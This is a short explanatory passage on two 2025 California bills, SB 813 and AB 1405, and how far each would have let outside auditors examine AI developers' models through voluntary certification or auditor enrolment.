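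Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside review, but neither would have given an auditor a general right to examine a developer's models. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the state certify developers that volunteered. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models, which would have given it a reason to open them to the certifier. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. Enrolment could make it easier to deal with a dishonest auditor, but auditors would still need another law, or the developer's consent, to get R and N.
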